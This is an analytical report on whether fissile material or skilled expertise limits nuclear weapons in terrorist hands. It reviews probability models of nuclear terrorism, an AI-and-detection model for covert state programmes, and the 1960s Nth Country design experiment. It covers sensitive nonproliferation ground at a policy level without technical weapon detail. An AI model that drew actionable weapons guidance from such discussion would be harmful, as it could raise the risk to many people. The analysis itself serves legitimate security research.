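# Knowledge, Skilled People or Material: What Limits Nuclear Weapons in Non-State Hands

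## What a nuclear weapon takes, and what the dispute is about

A nuclear weapon is a bomb that gets its energy from splitting atomic nuclei, or from splitting some and fusing others. Nine states have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. As far as the public record goes, no terrorist group has had one. A non-state actor is a group, such as a terrorist organisation, that acts without a government's authority, and specialists have argued for about fifty years over what prevents such groups from getting nuclear weapons. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment warned that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear explosive if it were given enough of the right material. Much of the later argument is about whether a group could get that material.

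Some specialists think that non-state groups have lacked the material for a nuclear weapon, while others think they have lacked the skilled people and organisation to use it. Artificial intelligence has made this disagreement matter in practice. A model that explains physics and engineering to anyone who asks would change a good deal if groups have lacked expertise, but little if they have lacked uranium.

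### The requirements

A nuclear explosion requires fissile material, which here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. It is the only ingredient with no substitute. Both materials are made in industrial plants, and neither can be mined in usable form.

Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists other requirements: physicists and chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions able to run a large construction project, and somewhere to test the result. Dennis calls the list incomplete, and it describes what a nation would need. A terrorist group might not need everything on it, since it may never intend to test a weapon. But it would also need secrecy, because it has no national border to protect its work, and every police force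 that learned of the project would try to stop it.

A nuclear weapon also takes time and an organisation that can hold the project together throughout. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, divides a weapons programme into research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into a usable weapon) and delivery. Each stage calls for different skills, and a programme has to complete all of them. Organisation is a requirement in its own right largely because somebody has to recruit and pay people with these skills, keep them quiet and make their work fit together.

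A good part of the dispute depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and send, such as equations, drawings and instructions. Tacit knowledge is the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea in the mid-twentieth century, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

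The line between the two shifts over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built that skill into a machine, and a laboratory now needs only someone who has learned to run it. This process, in which tools and standard equipment take over work that once required a trained person, is usually called deskilling. A claim that a step needs tacit knowledge may therefore stop being true as equipment improves.

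### Making the material and getting hold of it

The costs of the first nuclear weapons are the best documented. The figures below, from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, cover the American wartime programme to the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

| Part of the project | Main task | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Enriching uranium | $1,188 million | 63% |
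| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium | $390 million | 21% |
| Special operating materials | Uranium and other inputs | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing the weapons | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | Research, overheads, heavy water | $134 million | 7% |

In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) uses the project's spending to show that the bomb required industry as well as science. About 80 percent of the money went on plants for making fissile material, and 4 percent went on the Los Alamos laboratory. Nearly three quarters of the total was spent on construction rather than operation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, made much the same point to Congress in 1945, saying that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein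 applies the point to wartime Germany, whose physicists were not very far behind in their understanding but whose government never got as far as an industrial programme.

Money is only a rough measure of difficulty. The Americans were in a hurry and did not know what would work, so they pursued three ways of enriching uranium in parallel, as the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* recounts. A country that already knew what worked could spend less. People can also fail at a cheap step. Still, the figures do establish that factories made up the bulk of the enterprise.

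So far, only states have run factories of that kind. They need land, power, a large workforce and years of steady funding, and they are hard to hide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) point out that enriching uranium and extracting plutonium either produce detectable emissions or require large, observable infrastructure. International monitors have therefore concentrated on those activities, treating the production of material as both a constraint on would-be nuclear states and a warning sign.

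A terrorist group has no realistic prospect of building such plants, so specialists usually imagine it stealing fissile material or buying it from someone who has. The group would then use the material to make a crude nuclear explosive, known as an improvised nuclear device. A "dirty bomb" is different because it scatters radioactivity without a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a committee study directed by Congress, also considers a state handing over a finished weapon. The committee calls this highly unlikely, partly because American investigators could examine a captured or detonated weapon and narrow down who had made it. But it thinks state help of any kind would substantially raise a group's chances of building its own device.

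There is nuclear material to steal. Roecker, in *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, a 2025 paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, counts 22 countries that hold highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. The Belfer Center's *Revitalizing Nuclear Security in an Era of Uncertainty*, a Harvard report with data to 2018, found nearly 20 well-documented cases since 1992 in which authorities seized stolen material. None involved enough for a weapon, though one attempted theft came close. These cases show that material does get stolen and suggest that it is stolen in small amounts, though the record omits any material that was never seized.

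Because nuclear material can be stolen, the question of what keeps a state from building a bomb is separate from the question of what would stop a group that already had the material. People often answer the second with evidence about the first. If a state programme lost ten years because its enrichment plant kept breaking down, the delay is evidence about engineers, management and tacit knowledge, but it has little bearing on a thief, who doesn't need an enrichment plant. If the state had the material and then struggled to turn it into a weapon, a thief would face some version of the same difficulty, with fewer people and no government support. A state needs scientists and factories largely, though not entirely, for the work that a group would try to skip.

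The group's weapon would also have to meet a lower standard than a state's. According to the National Academies, an improvised device would be less reliable than a weapon from a state's stockpile, with a less predictable yield and a greater risk of going off by accident. It could still kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city, and a group that wanted to do that might accept a risk of failure that no military would.

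### What it means for something to be the obstacle

Everyone in the dispute agrees that a nuclear weapon takes both material and skill. They disagree about which shortage is the binding constraint, meaning the one whose removal would most raise the chance of success if everything else stayed the same.

As an invented example, suppose a group has one chance in 1,000 of getting enough material and, if it gets it, one chance in 5 of producing a device that works. Its overall chance is one in 5,000. If it already had the material, that chance would rise to one in 5, a thousandfold increase. If it had perfect expertise instead, the chance would rise to one in 1,000, a fivefold increase. Material is the binding constraint here, though expertise still matters. If the two numbers were reversed, expertise would be the binding constraint. The calculation also treats the two chances as unrelated, but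 a capable organisation would probably do better at both. Published models of nuclear terrorism are more elaborate, but they multiply chances in much the same way.

The corresponding term for AI is uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than with the other means they already have. A model that repeats what is in any university library provides little uplift to someone who can use the library, even if its answers look alarming. Bajema and Zarka use the word more narrowly, for help to novices, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI improves the abilities of people who were already skilled. The distinction matters for nuclear weapons because a novice and a trained engineer lack different things.

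Constraint and uplift both concern capability, or what a group could do, rather than intent, or what it wants to do. Bajema and Zarka complain that writing on AI and weapons tends to conflate capability with intent. They say the two have rarely coincided in the history of weapons of mass destruction, partly because conventional weapons are easier to get, use and control. The Belfer Center report names al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as groups that did seek nuclear weapons. Roecker adds newer "accelerationist" movements, which hope to hasten the collapse of society. One of them, the now-disbanded Atomwaffen Division, expressed an interest in obtaining nuclear weapons.

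No non-state group has built a nuclear bomb, but if only a handful ever tried seriously, their failure is weaker evidence that the task is hard than hundreds of failures would be. This is one reason published guesses at the odds differ so widely. The Belfer Center report quotes one that a terrorist nuclear explosion within ten years is slightly more likely than not, and another that any single attempt has at most a one-in-a-million chance of success.

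### Three positions

The view that material is the obstacle has the most official backing. The National Academies committee calls acquiring enough fissile material "the most significant barrier" to an improvised device, and says outright that expertise is a lesser one. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, think a modern weapon is probably beyond a non-state actor but that a crude device might not be, given what is already public, so they see access to material as the main bottleneck. The Belfer Center report also cites government studies in several countries that found a crude device plausible for a sophisticated group. These judgements are about what a capable group could do once it had the material, not about how many such groups exist.

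The AI industry has taken the same side. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes access to high-quality nuclear material, "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge", as the principal bottleneck. This finding suits the Forum, which represents companies that build AI models. It is also not fully independent of Lackner and Kara, whose paper came out of workshops that the Forum funded. A better reason to take the conclusion seriously is that the National Academies, which had no commercial interest in the models, reached it two years earlier.

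Those who stress skilled people and organisation reply that obtaining the material is only the first difficulty. A bomb, they argue, also depends on tacit knowledge that no archive contains, an idea sociologists drew from the weapons laboratories, and on institutions that can bring many kinds of specialist together. Dennis holds a moderate version of this view, in which a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Dennis calls it a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. But Dennis is writing about states, and delay may affect a group differently. Losing three years costs a government money, whereas a group hiding with a stolen stock of uranium may not have three years, and it cannot replace material that it spoils. Dennis's moderate claim about states could therefore support a stronger one about terrorists,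 provided that they cannot skip the work that requires these skills.

The newest position is that AI could supply the scarce expertise and so help weaker actors build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog make the fullest case. They argue that large language models may soon substitute for the skilled personnel that a weapons programme has always needed, and may lower the barrier of tacit knowledge by guiding less experienced people through the work. In their worst case, frontier systems rival whole weapon design teams within a few years. They also argue that companies will make general-purpose models good at all of science because such models sell, and that these models will gain competence relevant to weapons as a result, even though there is no market for a specialised bomb-making tool.

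Allison and Herzog write mostly about states, which can use expertise to make material as well as weapons. Applied to terrorist groups, their argument depends on the previous one, because AI that replaces experts matters most if experts were what was missing. If material is the limit, even perfect advice leaves a group without uranium about where it was before, unless AI also helps it get the uranium. The Frontier Model Forum's experts worry about that possibility, since they see AI as accelerating existing threats to nuclear facilities, including theft.

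In the main reply, Bajema and Zarka write that AI cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and cannot replace hands-on experience in assembling complex nuclear systems. The point about material holds for a model that only produces text. The point about experience is a judgement on the AI of 2025, and they acknowledge that robotics, or models that match human knowledge in every field, could weaken it. They also remark that public models are prone to plausible errors that only an expert would catch, which is probably the point that will become outdated first.

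### What the evidence can settle

No single body of evidence decides between these positions, since nobody has observed a group acquire material and then try to use it. Formal models can show which obstacle matters most, but only under assumptions the modeler has to supply. In the 1960s an American laboratory asked young physicists to design a weapon from published sources, which tested explicit knowledge and little else. Histories of the weapons laboratories are the best source on tacit knowledge, although the people in them were building far better weapons than a terrorist would need. The experience of states that started late and statistics across many states can show how much foreign help and trained people contributed, but both are subject to the difficulty about factories described above.

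Only the records of Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State concern non-state actors directly. These cases are few, and a group that fails early never reaches the later obstacles, so its record cannot show how difficult those were. Surveys of specialists partly make up for this with informed opinion. Tests of AI models can measure what information a model can provide, but not what a person could do with it. To measure that, researchers have to observe people using AI on practical tasks. Nobody will run such a trial with plutonium, so researchers have to draw analogies to nuclear weapons from trials in other fields.

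## How models of nuclear terrorism and proliferation rank the obstacles

How the obstacles combine partly determines whether expert advice from an AI model makes a nuclear attack more likely. Most published models of nuclear terrorism multiply the chances of getting past each obstacle. People arguing informally often assume instead that the scarcest ingredient sets the limit.

### Two ways to combine obstacles

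Suppose a plot succeeds only if the group gets enough fissile material, has the skill to turn it into a working device, and everything else goes well, such as staying hidden and reaching the target. Using invented figures throughout, suppose the chances of these are 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Then suppose AI triples the chance of having the skill, and governments respond by improving security enough to halve the chance of getting the material.

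| Invented case | Material | Skill | Everything else | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| AI raises skill | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| AI raises skill, security improves | 0.005 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |

Tripling any term in a product triples the total, so in this example AI triples the risk. The risk also stays tiny, since 997 plots in 1,000 still fail. People who emphasize the first fact often think they disagree with people who emphasize the second. If they do, it is about whether two more successes in every 1,000 attempts is a lot, which depends on the harm. If an attack killed 100,000 people, the expected toll of each attempt would rise from 100 deaths to 300. Better security then reverses most of the increase without any action on AI, although the risk is still 50% higher than it was originally.

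The terms differ in how far they can rise, because no probability can exceed 1. Perfect skill could multiply the starting total by at most five, while guaranteed material could multiply it by 100, so the smallest term limits the total most.

Economists use another rule, called a Leontief production function, for goods that need their ingredients in fixed proportions. A factory with one engine and 400 wheels can build one car, and more wheels won't help. Suppose the invented figures are supplies instead of chances, so that the group has 1 percent of the material it needs, 20 percent of the skill and half of everything else. Under this rule it is 1 percent of the way to a bomb, and raising its skill to 60 percent brings it no closer.

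Both rules can hold at once. For a single group at a given time, material works roughly like a threshold, and if the group doesn't have enough, better advice gets it no closer to a weapon. But outsiders don't know which groups will ever get material, so an analyst looking at all possible plots has to treat getting it as a matter of chance. Skill then raises the overall risk in proportion, because it would help in the rare cases where a group did get material. Advice can therefore increase the overall risk even though the typical group has no uranium and can do little with advice.

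Multiplying average chances also assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. For example, one group in five might be competent, with a 0.05 chance of getting material and a 0.8 chance of using it successfully. The other four might have no chance of getting material and only a 0.05 chance of using it successfully if they had it. The averages are still 0.01 and 0.2, but a group picked at random has a 0.008 chance of success, four times the original figure, because the groups that can get material are also the most able to use it.

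If AI instead raises the skill of the four weak groups from 0.05 to 0.55, average skill again triples to 0.6, but the risk does not change because none of those groups can get material. The same average uplift can therefore have quite different effects on risk depending on whether it goes to novices or to people who were already skilled.

AI might also ease several steps at once. If it raised the material term by half, tripled the skill term and raised everything else by a fifth, their product would rise more than fivefold.

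### How many hurdles, and how high

*Nuclear Terrorism Redux* (2010), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, divides opinion into two schools. "Conventionalists" think a nuclear terrorist attack will happen eventually, while "skeptics" think people overstate the possibility. The political scientist John Mueller, a prominent skeptic, bases his case on a product model with many terms.

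Mueller's *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists 20 obstacles that a group would have to overcome one after another. Many have little to do with physics. The plotters must trust insiders and criminals who could betray them or keep raising the price. They must recruit skilled people, hold the team together for months or longer, and keep families and neighbours from wondering where its members have gone. Mueller grants that no single obstacle is impossible to overcome. But if the group has a 50 percent chance at each, which he considers heavily biased in its favour, its chance of overcoming all 20 is less than one in a million. With a one in three chance at each, the odds fall to one in more than three billion.

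The multiplication is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. With an 80 percent chance at each of 20 hurdles, a group would succeed about one time in 87, and with a 90 percent chance, about one time in eight. Mueller's 50 percent is not based on any measurement, and the number of hurdles is partly the analyst's choice. Splitting "assemble a team" into recruiting it and keeping it, with a 50 percent chance for each, halves the estimated chance of success without any new evidence about terrorists.

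Mueller also uses the same probability for every hurdle. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is the chance of passing a hurdle given that the group has passed all the earlier ones. But a group that had recruited insiders, escaped pursuit and carried its material across several borders would be unusually able, so its chances at the later hurdles should be better than at the start.

Even so, Mueller's list is a useful corrective to arguments about AI, because so much of it concerns loyalty, secrecy and money. If, for illustration, five of the 20 hurdles concerned technical knowledge and AI removed them completely, then with a 50 percent chance of clearing each hurdle, the overall chance of success would grow 32-fold, to about one in 33,000.

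Levi (2007), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, reasons in a similar way but reaches a less extreme position. According to Potter's review of the book, *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, Levi starts from an asymmetry between the plotters, who have to complete every step, and the defence, which has to succeed only once. Levi calls this "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", meaning that what can go wrong for the terrorist might well go wrong. No single defence therefore has to be very good. In a talk at the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Levi said that even a small increase in the rate of failure at each stage can add up to a substantial fall in risk. If a plot has ten stages and the defence makes each of them 5 percent less likely to succeed, the whole plot becomes 40 percent less likely to succeed. Small changes also compound in the attacker's favour. An AI model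 that made each stage 5 percent more likely to succeed would make the whole plot 63 percent more likely to succeed, though a study of any single stage would show little change.

Levi said in the same talk that "design is not the hard part", and compared plans for a bomb to a car manual, which does not enable its owner to build a car in the garage. Levi also objected to the habit of assuming that terrorists who manage one difficult thing, such as getting the uranium, will manage the rest. This objection counts against the dependence described above. It has some force, since stealing and engineering are different skills and a group that is good at one may be very bad at the other. But patience, money and discipline help with both, so the objection is weaker where those matter.

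Levi also considers how the plotters see their odds, which a simple chain of hurdles leaves out. Many terrorist organisations appear to be cautious about tactics. Their members will die for an operation, but the leaders don't want to waste them on one that will probably fail. Potter cites Levi's comparison with cocaine, which by American estimates had between a 35 and a 70 percent chance of getting from South America to the United States. A trafficker with many shipments can accept those odds, but a group with one irreplaceable stock of material might not, so even a leaky border could deter it. Another review, Times Higher Education's *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, contrasts the ten-foot terrorist of worst-case analysis with Levi's more ordinary one, who is short of resources and as likely as anyone else to make mistakes. AI could therefore increase the number of attempts just by making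 a group more confident, whether or not that confidence was justified.

Potter broadly agrees with Levi but finds the arguments sketched rather than fully developed, and thinks Levi neglects the finished weapons in Russian and American arsenals. Potter also points out that Murphy's Law applies to governments. A layered defence helps less if one agency's mistake weakens several layers at once.

### Bunn's calculation

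The most cited model uses much the same arithmetic as Mueller's but gives a far higher risk. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes that two groups in the world are capable enough to have some chance of success, and that each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. Bunn divides attempts among theft, purchase and supply by a state, each with its own chance of success, for an overall acquisition chance of 20 percent. The group then has a 40 percent chance of turning what it has acquired into a working nuclear explosive, and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. Each attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance of success. With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of an attack somewhere in the world is about 3.4 percent in a year and 29 percent in a decade.

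Bunn calls this "one plausible estimate" and invites readers who dislike the figures to put in their own. Halving both the acquisition and the construction terms lowers the ten-year figure to 8 percent. Making each term certain in turn, while leaving the others unchanged, shows how much that term holds a group back.

| Step in Bunn's example | Bunn's value | Ten-year risk if this step were certain |
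|---|---|---|
| Acquiring a weapon or material | 0.20 | 86% |
| Turning it into a working explosive | 0.40 | 60% |
| Delivering and detonating it | 0.70 | 39% |

On these figures, material is the main constraint, but only by a small margin. A perfect technical adviser would double the risk over ten years. The gap between 0.20 and 0.40 is also well within the range of honest disagreement, and someone could swap the two numbers and be hard to prove wrong. Bunn's model is a good way to state the view that material matters most, but it provides little evidence for that view.

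In Mueller's terms, Bunn's result of 5.6 percent, or about one in 18, is what a group would face if it had an 87 percent chance of clearing each of 20 hurdles. Lowering that chance to 50 percent per hurdle reduces the result to one in a million. Neither Bunn nor Mueller has data that could distinguish between the two per-hurdle figures.

A 2007 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk called the calculation detailed and plausible, but also stressed how hard it evidently is to get fissile material. If getting it were ten times harder than Bunn's example assumes, the acquisition term would drop to 0.02. Guaranteed material would then multiply the chance of success by 50, while perfect skill would still multiply it by only 2.5, making material the main constraint by a wide margin.

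Bunn concedes that the rate of attempts is uncertain too. The public record contains three to six known attempts over fifteen years, which suggests that each group has a 10 to 20 percent chance of trying each year. He uses 30 percent in the example because he assumes that other attempts went unnoticed. At 15 percent, the ten-year risk falls from 29 percent to about 16 percent.

No nuclear terrorist attack has occurred in the twenty years since Bunn published the model, but this is only weak evidence against it. At a risk of 3.4 percent a year, the chance of twenty years without an attack is about one half, so an open-minded reader should only double the odds they give Mueller's view over Bunn's. The record is stronger evidence against higher estimates. In a 2018 retrospective from NDU Press, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (not the David Allison who wrote with Herzog) illustrates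 how a 10 percent yearly risk becomes a near-certainty over 50 years. At that rate, the chance of twenty years without an attack would be about one in eight.

Bunn's main purpose was to compare policies. If better security halves the success rate of thefts, makes illicit purchases 40 percent less likely to succeed and discourages a fifth of attempts, the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 14 percent. Bunn also considers a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed, and calculates a risk of 9.4 percent. That figure is wrong because the printed calculation applies the 40 percent reduction to the yearly risk of 0.034 instead of the 0.056 chance per attempt. The correct figure is about 15 percent, so the two policies reduce the risk by nearly the same amount.

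### What remains once a group has the material

AI would be most likely to change Bunn's 0.40 probability of building a device, which is also the term technical experts disagree about most directly. In *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, published alongside the model, Bunn and Wier (2006) argue that a capable group with enough material might well succeed. They say skeptics confuse the difficulty of making the material, on which Iraq spent its billions, with the difficulty of making the weapon, and hold terrorists to a military standard.

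Their evidence consists largely of official assessments. According to a 1998 US Defense Department report, producing the material accounted for 90 percent of the overall difficulty, and terrorist groups that had it could "likely" make a crude device. In November 2001, American intelligence officials judged that there was a real possibility of al-Qaeda developing one. Senator Joseph Biden reported that the US weapons laboratories, when asked, said terrorists with the material could make a crude bomb, and that the laboratories later built a demonstration device without the nuclear material.

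These assessments carry weight because they come from people who knew how weapons work, but that expertise also makes them weaker evidence about novices. A demonstration by a weapons laboratory shows that the task needs no exotic parts. However, its staff have more relevant experience than almost anyone else. If novices mainly lack judgement that comes from practice, the staff would probably not notice that obstacle, because they already have that judgement.

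Mueller cites experts on the other side. Christoph Wirz and Emmanuel Egger, senior physicists at Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, concluded that the job "could hardly be accomplished by a subnational group". Stephen Younger, who once directed nuclear weapons research at Los Alamos, called the idea of an isolated terrorist group making a bomb "farfetched at best". According to Potter, most specialists in the late 2000s accepted that a group could make a crude weapon from highly enriched uranium without a state's help, but they agreed much less about how skilled or large the group would have to be.

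Bunn and Wier leave room for that doubt. Their conclusion is about a "sophisticated" group, and they acknowledge that a nuclear attack would be among the hardest a terrorist group could attempt. They also note that many of al-Qaeda's recruits had little technical expertise, and that neither al-Qaeda nor Aum Shinrikyo appeared to have assembled the necessary capabilities. To the objection that small, hunted cells cannot run a large project, they answer that a single cell might be enough. But limiting the conclusion to sophisticated groups means that lack of skill is still an obstacle. Bunn and Wier have moved the skill requirement from building the weapon to deciding which groups count as capable. Bunn does the same in his model, which starts with only two groups worldwide.

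How much AI advice could raise the risk depends partly on how likely a group is to succeed without it. If a capable group with material already has a 40 percent chance of success, perfect advice can raise that chance 2.5 times at most. If the skeptics are right and the chance is closer to one in 100, it could in principle rise a hundredfold. People who think construction is easy therefore have less reason to worry about AI as a technical adviser, though they should already be worried about terrorism. The actual increase would depend on why the task is hard, since advice does little for a group held back by poor workmanship or betrayal.

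### Where the probabilities come from

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, object to putting numbers on nuclear terrorism. They point out that estimates of its likelihood differ by up to nine orders of magnitude, from one in three billion to more than one in two. They present both ends of the range as annual probabilities, which misrepresents both, because Mueller's figure is per attempt and Graham Allison's "more likely than not" covered a decade. Converting them to the same basis would still leave a very large gap.

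Their explanation is that nuclear terrorism is a "virtual risk", the geographer John Adams's term for a risk about which too little is known for any probability to mean much. Insurers can set premiums for young drivers because they have records of many accidents. Without such records, analysts rely on judgement, which can be reasonable if it draws on similar events. Downes and Hobbs think that nothing similar enough exists here. They cite the probabilities Bunn assigns to buying material illicitly, which rest on the experience of two groups that both failed.

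They also criticise the form of the models. Chains of probabilities come from engineering, where a part such as a valve has a steady failure rate, but terrorists adapt to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but hostage-taking and assassination attempts rose and killed about as many people. Bunn says that adversaries may likewise respond to security at nuclear sites by becoming more capable instead of giving up, though the equations don't represent this. Downes and Hobbs add that a model should work out the chance of a group choosing a given course from the group's aims and abilities. In the existing models, the analyst has to supply that probability at the outset.

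In *More Nuclear Terrorism*, Lewis describes an exchange in which Levi and Graham Allison disagreed about how likely an attack was, though both said the precise probability didn't matter because even a small chance of such a catastrophe deserves attention. They may be right when the question is whether to take nuclear terrorism seriously, but their reasoning doesn't extend to ranking the obstacles, which depends on the relative sizes of the models' terms, and those are also guesses.

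Downes and Hobbs still think the models are useful for organising thinking and finding out where people disagree. By that modest standard, Bunn's model does well. It splits the vague dispute over whether terrorists could build a bomb into three questions that researchers can look for evidence on: how many groups would try, how well states guard their material, and how capable a group would be once it had some.

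### A race between hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog, who argue that AI may replace scarce weapons experts, also offer the most developed formal model that includes AI. Unlike Bunn's model, it estimates the chance that a covert nuclear programme escapes detection over ten years. They describe the model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

The model centres on a Relative Advantage Index, calculated as P minus D. P is the capability of technologies that help a programme stay hidden, including AI, 3D printing and simulation software. D is the capability of technologies that help the rest of the world find it, such as satellites, inspections and the analysis of trade data. P starts at 20 and D at 50, in units that have no meaning outside the model, so the index starts at −30, which means detection has the advantage.

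The two sides improve in different ways. P follows a logistic curve, which rises fast and then levels off:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

Here t is the number of years since 2025, g is the growth rate and 120 is the ceiling. D stays flat except for jumps of 5 points in year three and 4 points in year seven. Allison and Herzog chose jumps because governments have historically improved detection after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, whereas commercial demand drives AI forward continuously.

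A second S-shaped curve turns the index into a probability of detection, which never falls below 10 percent. (One printed version of the formula has a sign reversed, but the results follow the correct version.) The world detects a programme about 98 percent of the time when the hiders are 10 points behind, and about 12 percent of the time when they are 10 points ahead. Allison and Herzog assume that some state attempts a covert programme once every twenty years on average. They multiply this rate by the chance of escaping detection and add up the results over the decade to get the expected number of hidden programmes, from which they calculate the chance of at least one.

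They consider three scenarios. In "Limited AI", models level off at about the ability of a good graduate student, and P initially doubles every three years. P doubles about every two years in "Disruptive AI" and every seven months in "Transformative AI". For each scenario, they also test a detection "moonshot", with three large jumps early in the decade, and a version in which more states try, at up to four times the usual rate, if the hiders gain a big enough lead.

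| Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years | Limited AI | Disruptive AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary detection | 16% | 23% | 33% |
| Detection moonshot | under 1% | 12% | 32% |
| Ordinary detection, more states tempted | 16% | 30% | 76% |
| Moonshot, more states tempted | under 1% | 12% | 59% |

Because the detection curve is so steep, each year in which the hiders are ahead adds about the same amount of risk, and the top row roughly tracks the number of those years. The hiders lead for a little under four years of the decade with Limited AI, between five and six with Disruptive AI and nearly nine with Transformative AI. Progress even faster than a doubling every seven months would therefore change little, since they already lead for most of the decade. With the rate of attempts fixed, a lead lasting all ten years would raise the risk to only about 36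 percent. The jump to 76 percent comes from the assumption that more states would try. The main restraint in the fastest scenario is therefore states' political willingness to try, so Allison and Herzog recommend controlling the spread of the technology and reducing states' reasons for wanting a bomb, as well as improving detectors.

Almost all the inputs are assumptions. Allison and Herzog chose the starting values to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead, and they say they based the temptation figures on plausibility rather than precedent. The rate of attempts has a firmer basis. They count about ten advanced states that could build a bomb but haven't, give each a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting a secret programme, and check the total against the covert programmes uncovered since 1991.

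The growth rates are the weakest part of the model. Allison and Herzog take them from the spread of 3D printing, the doubling of transistors on a chip and the pace of AI. But AI models' scores on some measure may double every seven months without making an enrichment plant any easier to hide. How far progress in AI improves concealment is unknown, and Allison and Herzog assume an answer. They acknowledge the political scientist Alexander Montgomery's contrary suggestion that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, as they did with earlier ones. They reply that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already use it. This is a fair point about learning to use the software, but it is less convincing when applied to building a plant.

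By their own formula, raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would cut the risk in the fastest scenarios by about 6 percent, not by half as they conclude, because it lowers the chance of escape only from 90 to 85 percent.

Little of this applies to terrorist groups. The model covers attempts by states and defines success as a programme that nobody notices, whether or not it produces a bomb. It has no separate terms for material and skill. Both are included in P, where limits on material serve only as a reason for the ceiling, so the model cannot be used to rank one against the other. A state has to hide factories for years, while a group with stolen material has to hide a theft, some people and a workshop. Satellites and inspections do little against such a group. Police work and guards do more, but D does not cover them.

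The temptation term carries over better. Bunn also expects the number of attempts to depend on how a group rates its chances, and Levi's cautious plotters would not try if they expected to fail. Neither Bunn nor Allison and Herzog have data on how much a few weeks with a capable AI model would change a would-be plotter's estimate. In the fastest scenario, increased willingness to try accounts for more of the risk than all of AI's help with concealment.

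## The Nth Country Experiment: designing from published sources

In Bunn's model, a capable group with stolen material has a 40 percent chance of producing a working explosive. That figure covers both designing the device and building it. Only one experiment on the public record tested the design step directly. From 1964 to 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, had a few young physicists try to design a bomb using only published sources.

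### Guarding ideas or guarding material

The US government had been arguing about the value of nuclear secrets since 1945. Shapin recounts in *Loose Talk* (2021) that, days after Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project that covered the basic physics and how the work was organised. The report sold more than 103,000 copies by the end of 1946, and Soviet scientists read it avidly in translation. Officials justified publishing it by arguing that specialists already knew the information, that it would come out soon anyway, or that no other country needed it to build a bomb.

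In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed controlling the material and letting the knowledge spread. Congress took the opposite approach that year by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which focused on guarding the knowledge. Under the Act, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if they had no connection to the government.

By the early 1960s officials were worrying about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Secrecy about weapon design would slow that spread only if competent physicists couldn't work out a design in a library. Historians still know little about who at Livermore decided to test whether they could, or why. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits Pentagon officials, and the Guardian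 once called the experiment a US Army project. But Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, pointed out that the laboratory belonged to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

### How the laboratory ran it

The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that campaigns for the release of government records, published a collection of documents on the experiment in January 2025. The most informative of the new documents is *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), in which two of the physicists and their supervisor describe the secret briefings they gave around the government. Censors removed most of the text, but much of what remains concerns how the laboratory ran the exercise.

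James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told the audiences that after the war many people had believed the bomb had a secret that would fit on a few pieces of paper. He said most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints. The laboratory wanted to know how little a country needed to produce a design, so it left out politics and all problems of engineering and fabrication, and assumed that the country had the nuclear material. The task was to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, which the laboratory defined only loosely as enough for a few such weapons to affect a small nation's foreign relations.

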